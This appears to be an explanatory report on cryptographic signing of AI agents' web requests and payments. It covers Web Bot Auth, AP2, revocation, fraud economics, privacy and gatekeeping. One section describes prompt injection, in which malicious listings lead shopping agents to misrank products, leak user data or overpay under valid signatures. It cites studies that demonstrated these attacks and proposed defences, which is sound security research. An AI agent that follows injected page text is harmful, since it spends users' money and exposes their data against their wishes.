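Requests to a website often pass through other companies' servers, which can alter them. If a server changes a part of the request that the signature covers, the signature check fails. Meunier and Major tell operators of such servers not to remove signatures. The server can also check the signature itself and pass on the result, as Cloudflare does for its customers.

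A website that receives an unsigned request from an agent can refuse it and ask for a signed one, because the agent is still connected. A viewer who finds an unsigned photo can't ask the camera to sign it. AP2 is stricter, because the shop must not complete an order without a valid mandate.

But a shop can't refuse every unsigned visitor, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. An agent that imitates a person using Chrome looks like an ordinary customer and can try to pay through the usual checkout with a saved card. Meunier and Major accept that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender. Unsigned web visits are therefore as ambiguous as unsigned photos, and shops can require signatures only for services that people don't use directly.

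### Who gains from checking

A shop has a direct financial reason to check whether an AI agent's order is signed, whereas social platforms rarely lose money directly when they lose a photo's provenance record. Suppose the shop earns $40 on a $940 ticket order and loses $940 if the order is fraudulent. It breaks even when 40/980, or about 4%, of orders are fraudulent. If 6% of agents' unsigned orders were fraudulent, the shop would lose about $19 per order on average and should refuse them. If 1% of signed orders were fraudulent, it would earn about $30 per order on average and should accept them.

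The size of the gain depends on who pays for fraud. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but lets payment networks decide who is liable. If a network made the bank cover every disputed order, the bank would have more reason than the shop to check.

A signed web request also requires fewer companies to cooperate than a signed photo does. It needs little more than an agent that signs and a website that checks the signature. Cloudflare's checks make this cheaper for websites, much as free certificates made HTTPS cheaper. An agent's operator and a single large shop can benefit even if nobody else takes part.

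### Authorised agents that someone has misled

A web page or product listing can contain text that an AI agent mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on limits set by the user to contain the damage.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested this attack on the first version of AP2 and argues that AP2's signatures protect what the agent carries out but not how it decides. According to Aviv and colleagues, the test showed that malicious content could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak user data, even though the mandates were properly signed.

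Aviv and colleagues then examined version 0.2, released in April 2026. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one configuration. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system and proposed defences. Their analysis assumes that attackers can't forge signatures, so the attacks target what the agent sees before it signs. The results are a reason for caution, though a real payment company may have fraud checks that the test system lacked.

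The resulting false record is harder to spot than Nikon's. Nikon's camera signed a picture it hadn't taken, but here the agent did place the order and the user did set the limits. If a malicious listing led the agent to pay $1,000 for two poor seats at an approved shop, every signature would be correct. Hardware attestation wouldn't help either, because the agent would be running the software it was supposed to run.

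AP2's documentation says the user's limits ensure that the worst-case damage is "strictly bounded", in this example to $1,000. But *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that limits help only if whoever sets up the agent uses them, and that AP2's sample program for users who stay present leaves them empty. Those users approve the final order themselves, so they should catch a wrong item or price if they read it carefully, but the order wouldn't show them that the agent had ignored a better offer. Spending limits also can't stop an agent from giving away personal information before anyone signs anything.

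### Revoking keys and permissions

Web Bot Auth has no formal revocation. If someone steals an agent's key, the operator removes the key from its published list, but each website may accept it until the site next refreshes its copy of the list. In Meunier and Major's example, websites may keep a copy for 24 hours, so a stolen key could work for up to a day after its removal. If the list goes offline, websites have to keep their old copy so that the outage doesn't lock out every legitimate agent. A day is still much better than in Nikon's case, where a validator accepted one false signature for more than six months.

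Users may also want to withdraw a permission. The mandates in AP2's examples expire after one hour, but if the concert tickets go on sale in three weeks, the permission has to last that long. AP2 recommends that the agent's maker let users manage their active mandates, so a user who no longer trusts the agent still has to rely on its maker. As a last resort, the bank can block the card. Unlike a false photo, which anyone can copy without going through a validator, an online payment has to go through a few companies that can stop it.

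### What a valid signature suggests

Visa's developer guide says that checking the signature ensures that an agent "comes from a trustworthy source", but Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature doesn't show that an agent is benign. A shop that sees only Visa's description could read too much into a valid signature, as viewers do with Content Credentials and as people once did with the browser padlock.

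Shops should be less likely than viewers to make this mistake, because a shop's software can apply a separate rule to each claim. A shop could let any signed agent browse, ask for a mandate before a purchase, and call the user back for orders above $500. Meunier and Major also advise websites to distinguish requests that fail the check from requests they couldn't check, for example because the list of keys was offline. But a small shop may use its provider's default setting and accept whatever the provider calls trusted.

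### Small agents, privacy and gatekeepers

In principle, a student who builds an agent can sign its requests as easily as Google can, because Web Bot Auth requires only a web address and a key. But anyone can abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again with another, so websites have reason to distrust addresses they don't know. This could make it hard for newcomers to build a record that earns trust. Visa's scheme adds another barrier because it is built around agents that Visa has approved.

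AP2's two ways of recording consent also affect small developers differently. If the agent's maker signs for the user, every shop and wallet provider has to decide whether to trust that maker, and many won't bother to do that for a small one. The other way uses a credential that the user gets from a bank, which works with any agent. This is better for competition, but banks or other issuers must first supply the credentials.

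Signatures can also make people easier to track. If each user's agent had its own permanent key, websites could follow that user from shop to shop. Meunier and Major therefore advise operators to use keys that represent a company or service, not a person. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the limits relevant to an order, so a shop needn't see which other shops the user would have accepted. Shops, however, want to recognise returning customers, and Visa's scheme aims to let them.

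*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets websites accept wanted agents and limit how many requests they make, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit a website that only wants to prevent overload, but would be less useful to a shop that needs to know who is responsible for a fraudulent order.

A few companies would also gain a great deal of control. An open standard can let everyone sign, but each website, or the company that protects it, still decides whose signatures to accept. Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth, checks its signatures for customers and worked with Visa on the payment version. Google created AP2 and sells AI agents that could use it. Giving AP2 to FIDO reduces Google's control over the text of the standard, but not over which agents Google's own services accept. The people who planned the IETF's work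 knew of this danger and asked the group to avoid creating new barriers for small agents and websites.
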